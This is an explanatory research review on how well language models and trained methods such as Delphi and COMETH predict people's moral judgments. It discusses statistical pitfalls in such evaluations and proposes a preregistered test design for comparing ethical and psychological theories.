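Before general-purpose models could predict moral judgments well, the main way to do so without a moral theory was to train a model on such judgments. The best-known example is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021 and trained on about 1.7 million judgments. Much of its training data came from existing collections, including Social-Chem-101, ETHICS and Scruples. Its developers didn't have to specify which considerations matter, because the model could learn which patterns in the wording went with "wrong" or "okay".

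Delphi's approach works poorly on exceptions to rules. On MoralExceptQA, which tests such exceptions, the extended version, Delphi++, was barely more accurate than always answering "not OK". A model trained on labels for ordinary acts probably learns that jumping a queue is rude, but its training data may include very few cases in which someone has a good reason to do it. GPT-4 later did far better on similar cases when asked directly, with no special training on them.

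Models trained on labels are still useful comparisons for a theory. They can learn the habits of a particular group of raters, such as which excuses Reddit voters forgive, and this should improve their predictions for that group. It also makes their general accuracy easy to overestimate. Delphi was trained on data from Social-Chem-101, so its score on cases from that dataset would be weak evidence of how well it judges unfamiliar conduct, even if the exact test cases were new to it.

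### Learning features from judgments with COMETH

A trained model like Delphi doesn't show which facts about a case led to its prediction. COMETH, the method presented in *Morality is Contextual*, is more transparent because it learns descriptive features from human judgments and gives each one a visible weight. One of its scenarios, in which a farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night, illustrates the method.

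1. The researchers collect judgments. They wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone emotionally, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and joining an illegal protest. A total of 101 people, mostly Spanish or French, answered "blame", "neutral" or "support". For the farmer, 18% chose blame, 24% neutral and 59% support.
2. A language model shortens each scenario to its main act, such as "shoots a stranger", and an algorithm groups similar acts together. This step turned out to be unnecessary here, since grouping the original sentences worked even better.
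3. Within each action, COMETH groups the scenarios that people judged similarly. It compares a scenario's shares sₖ with a group's average shares gₖ by calculating Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / gₖ), which is 0 when they are identical. A scenario joins the closest group if the result is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new one. Groups that become very similar merge. The farmer's group averages 8% blame, 33% neutral and 59% support, which gives about 0.06.
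4. A language model reads the groups and lists five short descriptive features for each, avoiding moral words. It then marks which features each scenario has. For the farmer, these include "rural barn", "late at night" and "armed attacker", although the scenario doesn't say that the stranger was armed.
5. A statistical model fits a weight to each feature so that the features predict a scenario's group. The farmer scores 1.02 for his own group and 0.74 for the next closest. Converted to probabilities over all five groups, these are about 38% and 28%.

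COMETH then predicts the most common answer in the most probable group. For the farmer this is "support", which matches the majority.

### How much COMETH improves on a direct question

The researchers ran COMETH with three open language models and also asked the same models to judge the scenarios directly. COMETH matched the majority's answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for asking directly. Random guessing among the three labels would match about 33% of the time, so asking directly was a very weak baseline.

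The paper's appendix gives higher figures for the direct question, from 31% to 64% depending on the model and prompt. These figures seem to include unusable answers as correct. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 gave no usable answers about euthanasia but still scored 100%. Subtracting the unusable answers brings the average back to about 30%, but that average then partly measures whether models follow the answer format.

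Qwen3-Next, the largest of the three models, always gave a usable answer, so it allows the cleanest comparison. The table gives the percentage of scenarios on which it matched the majority, averaged over the prompts.

| Action | Direct question | COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Lying out of self-interest | 44 | 31 |
| Lying to support someone | 59 | 35 |
| Euthanasia | 15 | 67 |
| Killing to protect | 54 | 91 |
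| Stealing | 34 | 79 |
| Illegal protest | 62 | 54 |
| Average | 45 | 59 |

With Qwen, COMETH raised the average score by about 15 points instead of doubling it, and it did worse than the direct question on three of the six actions. The direct question also asked for Qwen's own judgment, whereas COMETH had learned from the participants' answers. Qwen's 15% on euthanasia may mean that it disagreed with the participants, not that it couldn't have predicted their answers.

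The paper doesn't report how well the models would do if asked what most people would say, or how well always predicting the most common answer for each action would do. If participants supported nearly every killing in defence of someone else, the second method would nearly match COMETH's 91% without using any features.

The human labels are fairly uncertain too. Each participant saw only 50 scenarios, so each scenario has about 17 ratings. The farmer's shares correspond to 10, 4 and 3 people out of 17, so the 59% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. If seven people had chosen blame and six neutral, another sample could easily have produced a different most common answer.

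The test scenarios may also not have been fully held out. To fit the weights for an action, the researchers set aside two of its 50 scenarios, fitted on the rest, predicted the two and repeated this 25 times. But they seem to have formed the groups and chosen the features using all 50. "Rural barn" may be a feature only because the language model had already read the farmer's scenario. COMETH would probably score lower if the test scenarios were kept out of every step.

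Other tests in the appendix show that when a scenario is in its correct group, the group's most common answer matches the majority 78% to 98% of the time, depending on the action. Most of COMETH's errors therefore come from guessing the group from the features. Without the fitted weights, average scores were between 17% and 40%. With the contextual features that the researchers had built into the scenarios by hand, the average was 59%, the same as with the features Qwen found.

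### When people disagree

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested plain models on messier cases. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 real dilemmas posted on r/AmItheAsshole in the second half of 2024, with 51,776 judgments from commenters, or 32 per dilemma. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's jargon, to make it harder for models to rely on memory, and kept only the 7.2% that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. They used only the two main verdicts, that the poster was or wasn't in the wrong, and relabelled them "unacceptable" and "acceptable".

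Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The share of "acceptable" judgments differed between people and models by an average of about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Instructing a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender didn't narrow the gap.

The models' judgments were close to people's when at least 90% of commenters agreed. The gap grew as consensus fell, reaching about 0.34 for the GPT models when commenters were almost evenly split. On those dilemmas, even the best models often gave a single dominant verdict, usually "acceptable".

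A forecaster who predicted a 50% share for every dilemma, without reading any of them, would have an average gap of about 0.25, the same as the GPT models. The gap for each dilemma would be the size of the majority minus 0.5, and the dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas in each band from 50–60% agreement to 90–100%. The forecaster would do very badly on clear cases (a gap of about 0.45) and very well on divided ones (about 0.05). The models plainly have more information than this forecaster, but repeatedly asking them for a verdict is a poor way to get a forecast. Judging by the results of Dillion and colleagues, asking for the share directly would probably work better.

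Russo and colleagues also tried a solution based on the reasons people gave. They sorted the values mentioned in the comments and in the models' explanations into 60 categories, such as autonomy and honesty. The ten most common values made up 82% of the models' mentions but only 35% of people's. For each new answer, they then drew a few values that people often mention on that topic and had the model judge the dilemma in light of those values. The average gap fell to 0.08, and the gap on low-consensus dilemmas fell from 0.31 to 0.05.

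The researchers repeated the procedure with the six domains in a recent version of moral foundations theory instead of the 60 values, and found no improvement. Categories learned from people's own explanations therefore predicted better than the theory's domains. But the test favored the learned categories, because the researchers estimated each value's frequency from the whole dataset, including the test dilemmas. Drawing different values for each answer may also help just by making the model's answers more varied. Drawing from the 60 values with equal probability, regardless of how often people mention them, would be a useful control.

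### Panels of models

Using several models is another way to get more varied answers. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared the verdicts of seven models, including GPT-4, Claude Haiku and Llama 2, with the verdict in the top-voted comment on each of 10,826 posts from the same forum. The models chose among the forum's five verdicts.

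Individually, the models agreed poorly with Redditors. GPT-4 came closest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Llama 2 blamed only the author in 79% of posts, compared with 17% for Redditors. Most models were much more consistent with themselves than with one another.

The models were more informative as a group. The more models classified the post's author as not at fault, the larger the share of commenters who said the same, and the same pattern held for blaming the author. The share rose fastest as the number of agreeing models went from three to five. Sachdeva and van Nuenen conclude that the ensemble approximates the Redditors' consensus, but don't report a score comparing it with the best single model.

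When Russo and colleagues drew answers from a panel of different models on the Moral Dilemma Dataset, the average gap was 0.22, compared with 0.23 for o1, the best single model. On nearly even splits, the panel's gap was about 0.30, compared with 0.34 for the GPT models. The benefit is real but small. Models with different tendencies give different verdicts, so the panel is less one-sided than a single model. But Llama 2's tendency to blame nearly everyone doesn't match any large group of Redditors, so a split among models can match a split among people for the wrong reasons.

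### What a theory could add

A predictor can match people on most cases without responding to the facts that change their minds. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this by changing one aspect of a dilemma at a time. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Variations spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with people close to the person deciding.

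The researchers compared 22 models with 132 people on 20 dilemmas. People became 12.2 percentage points more willing to break the rule when the dilemma involved someone close, 10.5 points more willing when it described suffering, and 8.3 points more willing when it stressed the benefits. Stressing the benefits had the largest effect on most models. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched people's on 65% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts in the relationship versions correlated with theirs at only 0.28. OpenHermes, a much smaller model, matched people on 35% of the originals, but its shifts in the suffering versions correlated with theirs at 0.61. Each correlation rests on at most 20 dilemmas, so the exact figures are uncertain. They suggest that a model's agreement with people on a fixed set of cases is a poor guide to whether its judgments will shift as theirs do when the facts change.

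A theory could help here because it implies, before anyone collects judgments, which changes should matter. The universalisation account, for example, implied that the number of people who wanted the fishing hook would matter. COMETH can find such a feature only if it already varies across the scenarios.

To find out whether a theory adds anything, a researcher could start with the best forecast that uses no theory and fit

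predicted share = b₀ + b₁ × forecast + b₂ × theory score

to some of the cases. If including the theory score reduces the error on held-out cases, the theory contains information that the forecast lacks. For the internet bill, the forecast might be 60% and the theory score might record whether the request keeps to the flatmates' agreement. A useful deontological score would be higher in the cases where more people accept the act than the model had forecast. The regressions on the ADC model show that its components affect ratings, but they don't include a forecast of this kind, so they can't show what the components add to one.

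If b₂ is near zero, the theory could still describe people accurately, since the language model may have learned the same pattern from its training text. The theory would then have to be useful in another way, perhaps by requiring fewer human labels or by working on unfamiliar kinds of conduct. To test the second possibility with COMETH's data, a researcher could fit the weights for a theory's variables on five of the six actions and predict judgments of the sixth. A score for harm or broken trust might help predict what people think of a lie, whereas a feature such as "rural barn" would not.

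## Scoring the comparison and ruling out other explanations

Before comparing a theory with its rivals, a researcher has to choose a measure of error, and that choice can determine which predictor scores best. She also has to check that the theory caused any improvement, since extra analysis or a lucky wording can raise a score too.

### What each measure rewards

The simplest measures apply to labels. Suppose a model judges N acts. It correctly flags h of them as wrong, wrongly flags f acceptable ones and misses m wrong ones. Then

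accuracy = 1 − (f + m)/N, precision = h/(h + f), recall = h/(h + m).

A model can get perfect recall by flagging every act as unacceptable, and high precision by flagging only acts like murder. Accuracy counts both false alarms and misses, but when one label is much more common than the other, a model can score well by always predicting that label.

| Measure | What it rewards | What it overlooks |
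|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Matching the majority's label | How large the majority is |
| Precision | Flagging only acts that people call wrong | Wrong acts the model misses |
| Recall | Flagging every act that people call wrong | Acceptable acts the model flags |
| Correlation | Getting the order and relative spacing right | Ratings that are all too high, too low or too extreme |
| Mean absolute error | Being close to people's average rating | How much people disagree |
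| Mean squared error | Avoiding large misses | How much people disagree |
| Total variation distance | Predicting the share who give each answer | How far along the scale the misplaced answers are |

Correlation and absolute error can rank predictors differently. Suppose people's average ratings of four acts are −2, −1, 1 and 2. One predictor gives −4, −2, 2 and 4, which correlates perfectly with people's ratings but misses by 1.5 points on average. Another gives −1, −2, 2 and 1, which has a correlation of only 0.8 but misses by 1 point on average.

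Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings correlated highly with people's averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts higher than people did and bad acts lower. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human ratings had 57.

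A researcher could correct the exaggeration by using some of the cases to fit a line that predicts people's ratings from the model's, then applying it to the rest. This wouldn't fix the clumping, because two acts with the same score would still have the same score.

The count of 52 also depends on the number of raters. With 940 raters and a standard deviation of 1.4 points, even a gap of 0.1 points is statistically detectable. Dillion and colleagues caution that a statistically significant gap need not be a meaningful one. When they split their participants into random halves 1,000 times, the halves' average ratings of a scenario differed by 0.23 points on average. The models in their study missed by much more than that. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people's ratings (0.97), but its mean squared error was 1.00, so its typical miss was about one point on a nine-point scale. Qwen-3-32B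 had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.57.

Language models can distort tests of moral theories by exaggerating the effect of a factor. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments with four models, including GPT-4. Even where the models' answers correlated highly with people's, they tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because they varied less. A researcher who used such answers to estimate the importance of promises could therefore misjudge their weight even if the models ranked the cases correctly.

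### Sampling error and paired tests

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test cases as a random draw from a much larger pool. A prompt's accuracy p on n independent cases then has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error for 85% accuracy on 1,000 cases is √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. On 200 cases it is about 2.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 90%.

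When two prompts judge the same cases, the researcher should compare them case by case. Suppose prompt A gets 850 of 1,000 cases right and prompt B gets 870. Treating the scores as if they came from separate samples gives the two-point difference a standard error of 1.55 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose B corrects 45 of A's mistakes and makes 25 new ones. The other 930 cases don't distinguish the prompts, and McNemar's test uses only the 70 that do:

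z = (45 − 25)/√70 ≈ 2.4.

A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the prompts were equally good. If B had instead corrected 150 mistakes and made 130 new ones, the scores would not change, but z would be only 1.2.

Published accuracy scores alone can't settle a close comparison. In the 2023 test by Zhou and colleagues, the utilitarian prompt beat the justice prompt by 1.2 points across 3,000 everyday cases. That lead is about 2.9 standard errors if exactly one of the prompts was correct on 5% of cases, but only 1.5 if that happened on 19%, the maximum possible given their scores.

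These calculations assume independent cases, but moral datasets often contain many versions of one story. Suppose 1,000 cases consist of ten versions of each of 100 stories, and the model's successes on versions of the same story correlate at 0.3. The standard error is then √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9, times what it would be if the cases were independent. Miller found that accounting for this kind of clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for it by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

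Testing many prompts also raises the risk of false positives. Six prompts make 15 pairs, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54%. A simple correction is to require a p-value below 0.05/15, which the z of 2.4 above would not meet. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends combining paired comparisons with a correction of this kind whenever a study ranks more than two models. Madur reports that deliberation seemed to bring five models' verdicts closer together on 21 scenarios that had divided them (p = 0.026), but the result was no longer significant after adjusting for the study's other tests.

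### How well any predictor could do

Even a perfect predictor of a population's average judgment won't exactly match the average of a small sample. A researcher can estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, by randomly splitting each case's raters in half and correlating the two halves' averages across cases.

Suppose each case has 40 raters and the halves correlate at r = 0.80. Each half has only 20 raters, so this figure understates the reliability of the full average. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

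reliability = 2r/(1 + r) = 1.6/1.8 ≈ 0.89.

About 89% of the variation in the observed averages is then real variation between cases, and the rest is sampling noise. A perfect predictor would explain 89% of the variance and have a correlation of √0.89, or about 0.94. A predictor with a correlation of 0.84 explains 71% of the variance, which is about 79% of the explainable variance.

Absolute error has a similar limit. In the moral scenario study, the average ratings from two halves of the raters differed by 0.23 points. The average of all the raters has about half as much random error as that difference, so even a perfect predictor would miss by about 0.12 points.

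A model can match the average of several human raters better than one rater matches another, because averaging cancels some of each rater's noise. Agreement between individual raters is therefore not a ceiling on the model's score. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, three human raters and several language models scored how ill patients were. The human raters agreed with one another at about 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while GPT-4o agreed with their average at 0.85.

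### What a theory adds to a plain forecast

How much a theory score adds to a plain forecast depends on how far the two overlap. Let r₁ be the forecast's correlation with people's ratings, r₂ the theory score's correlation with them, and r₁₂ the correlation between forecast and theory score. Together, the two predictors explain this share of the variance:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂)/(1 − r₁₂²).

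Suppose the forecast correlates with people's judgments at r₁ = 0.84, the theory score correlates with them at r₂ = 0.6, and the two predictors correlate with each other at r₁₂ = 0.6. The forecast alone explains 70.6% of the variance in judgments, and the theory score alone explains 36%. Together they explain 72.0%, so the theory adds only 1.4 percentage points to the forecast. If r₁₂ were 0.3, the total would be 83.9% and the theory would add 13.3 points.

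The researcher should calculate the gain on held-out cases, using

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a case's human rating, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average human rating. On the cases used for fitting, an extra variable can never lower R², even if it consists of random numbers. On held-out cases, a useless variable tends to make predictions slightly worse. This matters when a theory with one variable competes with a model that has five, such as moral foundations theory.

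### Placebo theories and equal flagging rates

A theory-guided prompt may help only because it makes the model write an analysis. The natural control is a placebo prompt with the same length and layout but an irrelevant theory. For example, a researcher could replace the justice prompt's "impartiality and desert" with "balance and proportion" and have the model analyse the case by the requirements of garden design.

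*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) compared a prompt for computer programming with placebo prompts. The prompt told a model to follow the philosopher Karl Popper and try to refute its own solutions. With eight attempts per problem, a very small Qwen model solved 34.8% of problems without the prompt and 56.7% with it. But it also solved 56.7% when the prompt contained only the Popperian headings, and about 54% with a placebo of general good practice. Nearly all the benefit came from having some structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 95% and 97% in every condition, which left little room for any prompt to help.

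Programming has clear right answers, so these numbers may not carry over to moral judgment, but the design does. A garden-design prompt might distract a model from the moral question, making it too weak a baseline, so the comparison should also include a moral analysis that names no theory. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), another programming study, gave models real error reports from a different problem. The equivalent control here would be a competent utilitarian analysis of a different case. If that helped as much as an analysis of the right case, the benefit would not come from applying utilitarianism to the case being judged.

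A prompt can also change how readily a model flags acts as wrong without making it better at telling wrong acts from acceptable ones. Llama 2 is an extreme example, going from flagging almost nothing to flagging almost everything. Suppose people judge 500 of 1,000 acts to be wrong. With a plain prompt, the model flags 300 acts, 270 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 74%. With a theory-guided prompt, it flags 500 acts, 420 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 84%.

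To compare the prompts fairly, the researcher has the model rate how wrong each act is from 0 to 100 under each prompt, and counts the 500 highest-rated acts as flagged. If the plain prompt's top 500 also include 420 wrong acts, the whole ten-point gain came from a lower threshold. If they include 380, the plain prompt's accuracy is 76%, and eight points of the gain remain.

### New cases, other wordings and swapped theories

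Language models may have seen the test cases and their labels in training. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 96% used fixed sets of cases, which are more likely to leak into training data as they age. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but point out that theory-guided prompts raised the scores anyway. This answers the concern only if leakage helps every prompt equally. A model that has memorised the labels might score so well with a plain prompt that adding a theory cannot raise the score. Alternatively, writing a longer analysis might make the model more likely to recall the labels.

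To test for leakage, researchers can write new cases and compare the theory's gain on them with its gain on old ones. Dillion and colleagues tested the models' overall performance on new scenarios, but not a theory's gain. The average error was only 0.08 points higher than on the old scenarios, but correlations with human ratings fell from 0.97–0.98 to 0.89–0.95. Correlation can fall without predictions getting worse if the new cases have a narrower range of human ratings, so a leakage test should report both error and correlation.

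A theory may also score well because one wording of its prompt is unusually good. Suppose five wordings of a utilitarian prompt beat the plain prompt by 1, 2, 5, 0 and 2 points. The average gain is 2 points, but the wordings vary enough that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 4.3. Testing only the third wording would show a gain of 5 points. Adding test cases would not solve this, because it would only make the estimate for that wording more precise. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) addresses the related question of whether a model applies an ethical stance coherently when the prompt changes but the underlying moral conflict does not.

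Finally, the model's verdicts may not depend on the theory in the prompt. Along with the adherence checks described earlier, the researcher can swap the theories and see which verdicts change. If a utilitarian and a deontological prompt both raise accuracy by five points and produce the same verdicts even where the theories conflict, neither theory explains the gain. The researcher can also put deontological instructions under the heading "utilitarianism" to see whether the verdicts match the name or the content. Such tests are uncommon. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, only 13 of the 69 papers checked whether prompting could steer a model's moral approach.

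### Cases where the theories disagree

Average accuracy over a mixed dataset can mislead, because only cases where two theories conflict can show which one predicts better. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that verdicts are yes-or-no and the model applies each theory faithfully.

| Kind of case (invented data) | Cases | Utilitarian prompt matches people | Deontological prompt matches people |
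|---|---|---|---|
| The theories agree | 900 | 828 | 828 |
| A lie spares someone pain | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Harming one person saves several | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 873 | 883 |

Utilitarianism and deontology have similar average accuracy, at 87.3% and 88.3%, because two large differences nearly cancel out. Utilitarianism matches people's judgments on 70% of the lies and 20% of the harms, compared with 30% and 80% for deontology. The averages would also change if the dataset contained more lies.

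The 900 cases where the theories make the same prediction contribute nothing to a paired test between them, so a researcher with a limited budget should spend most of it on cases where the predictions differ. Those cases may be rare in daily life, so she also needs some ordinary cases to find out how well either theory predicts everyday judgments.

People's motives can be ambiguous even in dilemmas with a clear conflict, such as trolley problems. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) uses a method called process dissociation to estimate people's utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately, based on their answers to 20 dilemmas.

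The researcher has to choose scenarios where the theories' implications conflict, before seeing any answers, because choosing them by the answers can itself lower the measured agreement. In Madur's data, agreement among the five models was 0.78 over all 100 scenarios, where 1 is perfect, but 0.08 on the 21 that had divided them. Some of that drop was inevitable, because Madur selected those 21 for the models' disagreement.

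### A design for a decisive test

**Cases.** The researchers write 150 new stories, each in eight versions, one for each combination of favourable and unfavourable verdicts from utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. This makes 1,200 cases. For the internet bill, they could vary whether the absent flatmate can afford $30, whether she agreed to pay half, and whether the other flatmate asks out of fairness or spite. Experts on each theory judge the versions by that theory, and the researchers replace any story on which experts on the same theory disagree. They add 300 real anecdotes from after the models' training ended, and publish nothing until testing is over.

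Forty people from a representative national sample rate the moral acceptability of each case from 1 to 10. This requires 1,500 people, who each rate 40 cases and never see two versions of the same story. A separate group scores the intermediate variables, including outcome, duty, character, intention and harm.

**Competing models.** Several current language models forecast the share of people who will choose each rating. Each makes forecasts with a plain prompt, after a moral analysis without a theory, after a placebo analysis, and after an analysis based on each ethical theory or psychological model. The dyadic morality prompt includes intention and vulnerability. Every prompt has five wordings and describes the raters in the same way. In a separate conversation, the language models also state the verdict each theory implies, so that the researchers can check whether the language models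 followed the theory. Regressions then combine the plain forecast with the theory variables, the psychological variables, or both. The comparison also includes a method that learns its features from the ratings, such as COMETH.

The researchers use half of the stories and anecdotes to choose wordings and fit weights, and score everything on the held-out half. All eight versions of a story stay in the same half. The main measure is the mean absolute error of the predicted average rating, which they report alongside the noise ceiling. Total variation distance is a secondary measure.

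**Preregistered comparisons.** Before collecting ratings, the researchers publish four comparisons:

1. The best ethical prompt against the better of the two control analyses.
2. The best psychological prompt against the same control.
3. The plain forecast and psychological variables, with and without the theory variables.
4. The plain forecast and theory variables, with and without the psychological variables.

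They also fix the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.15 points. The number of independent cases needed to detect a difference δ is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × s²/δ²,

a simplified version of Miller's formula. Here s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences in error, z₁ depends on the accepted rate of false positives and z₂ on the desired chance of detecting a real difference. With four comparisons, an 80% chance of detection and s = 0.8, n is about 317. If the eight versions of a story correlate at 0.1, the number rises to about 540, so the 600 held-out story cases are enough.

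Two checks follow the approach of *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Comparing two runs of the plain prompt should show no difference, and comparing the plain prompt with one that includes some of the real ratings should show a large difference. If either check fails, the researchers have to fix the test before interpreting any other results.

| Result on held-out stories | What it would count for |
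|---|---|
| Theory variables cut the error by at least 0.15 points in comparison 3, and psychological variables add less than that in comparison 4 | The ethical theories, as predictors |
| The reverse | The psychological models |
| Both sets cut the error by at least 0.15 points | A model that combines them |
| Both confidence intervals lie entirely within 0.15 points of zero | Neither, since each adds too little to the other to matter |
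| An interval includes both zero and 0.15 | No conclusion without more cases |

Comparisons 1 and 2 instead test whether an analysis based on a theory or psychological model helps a language model forecast people's judgments. A theory could fail in those comparisons because the language model already uses the same considerations without the prompt, and still do well in comparison 3 because human scorers noticed something the language model didn't account for.

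The stories also test each theory without a language model. If people's judgments follow utilitarianism, their ratings should rise when only the utilitarian verdict changes from unfavourable to favourable, and should hardly change when only the deontological verdict does. If people judge the cases about lies by welfare, and the cases about money by whether a promise is kept, neither theory is better overall, and a model with different weights for different kinds of case should predict best.
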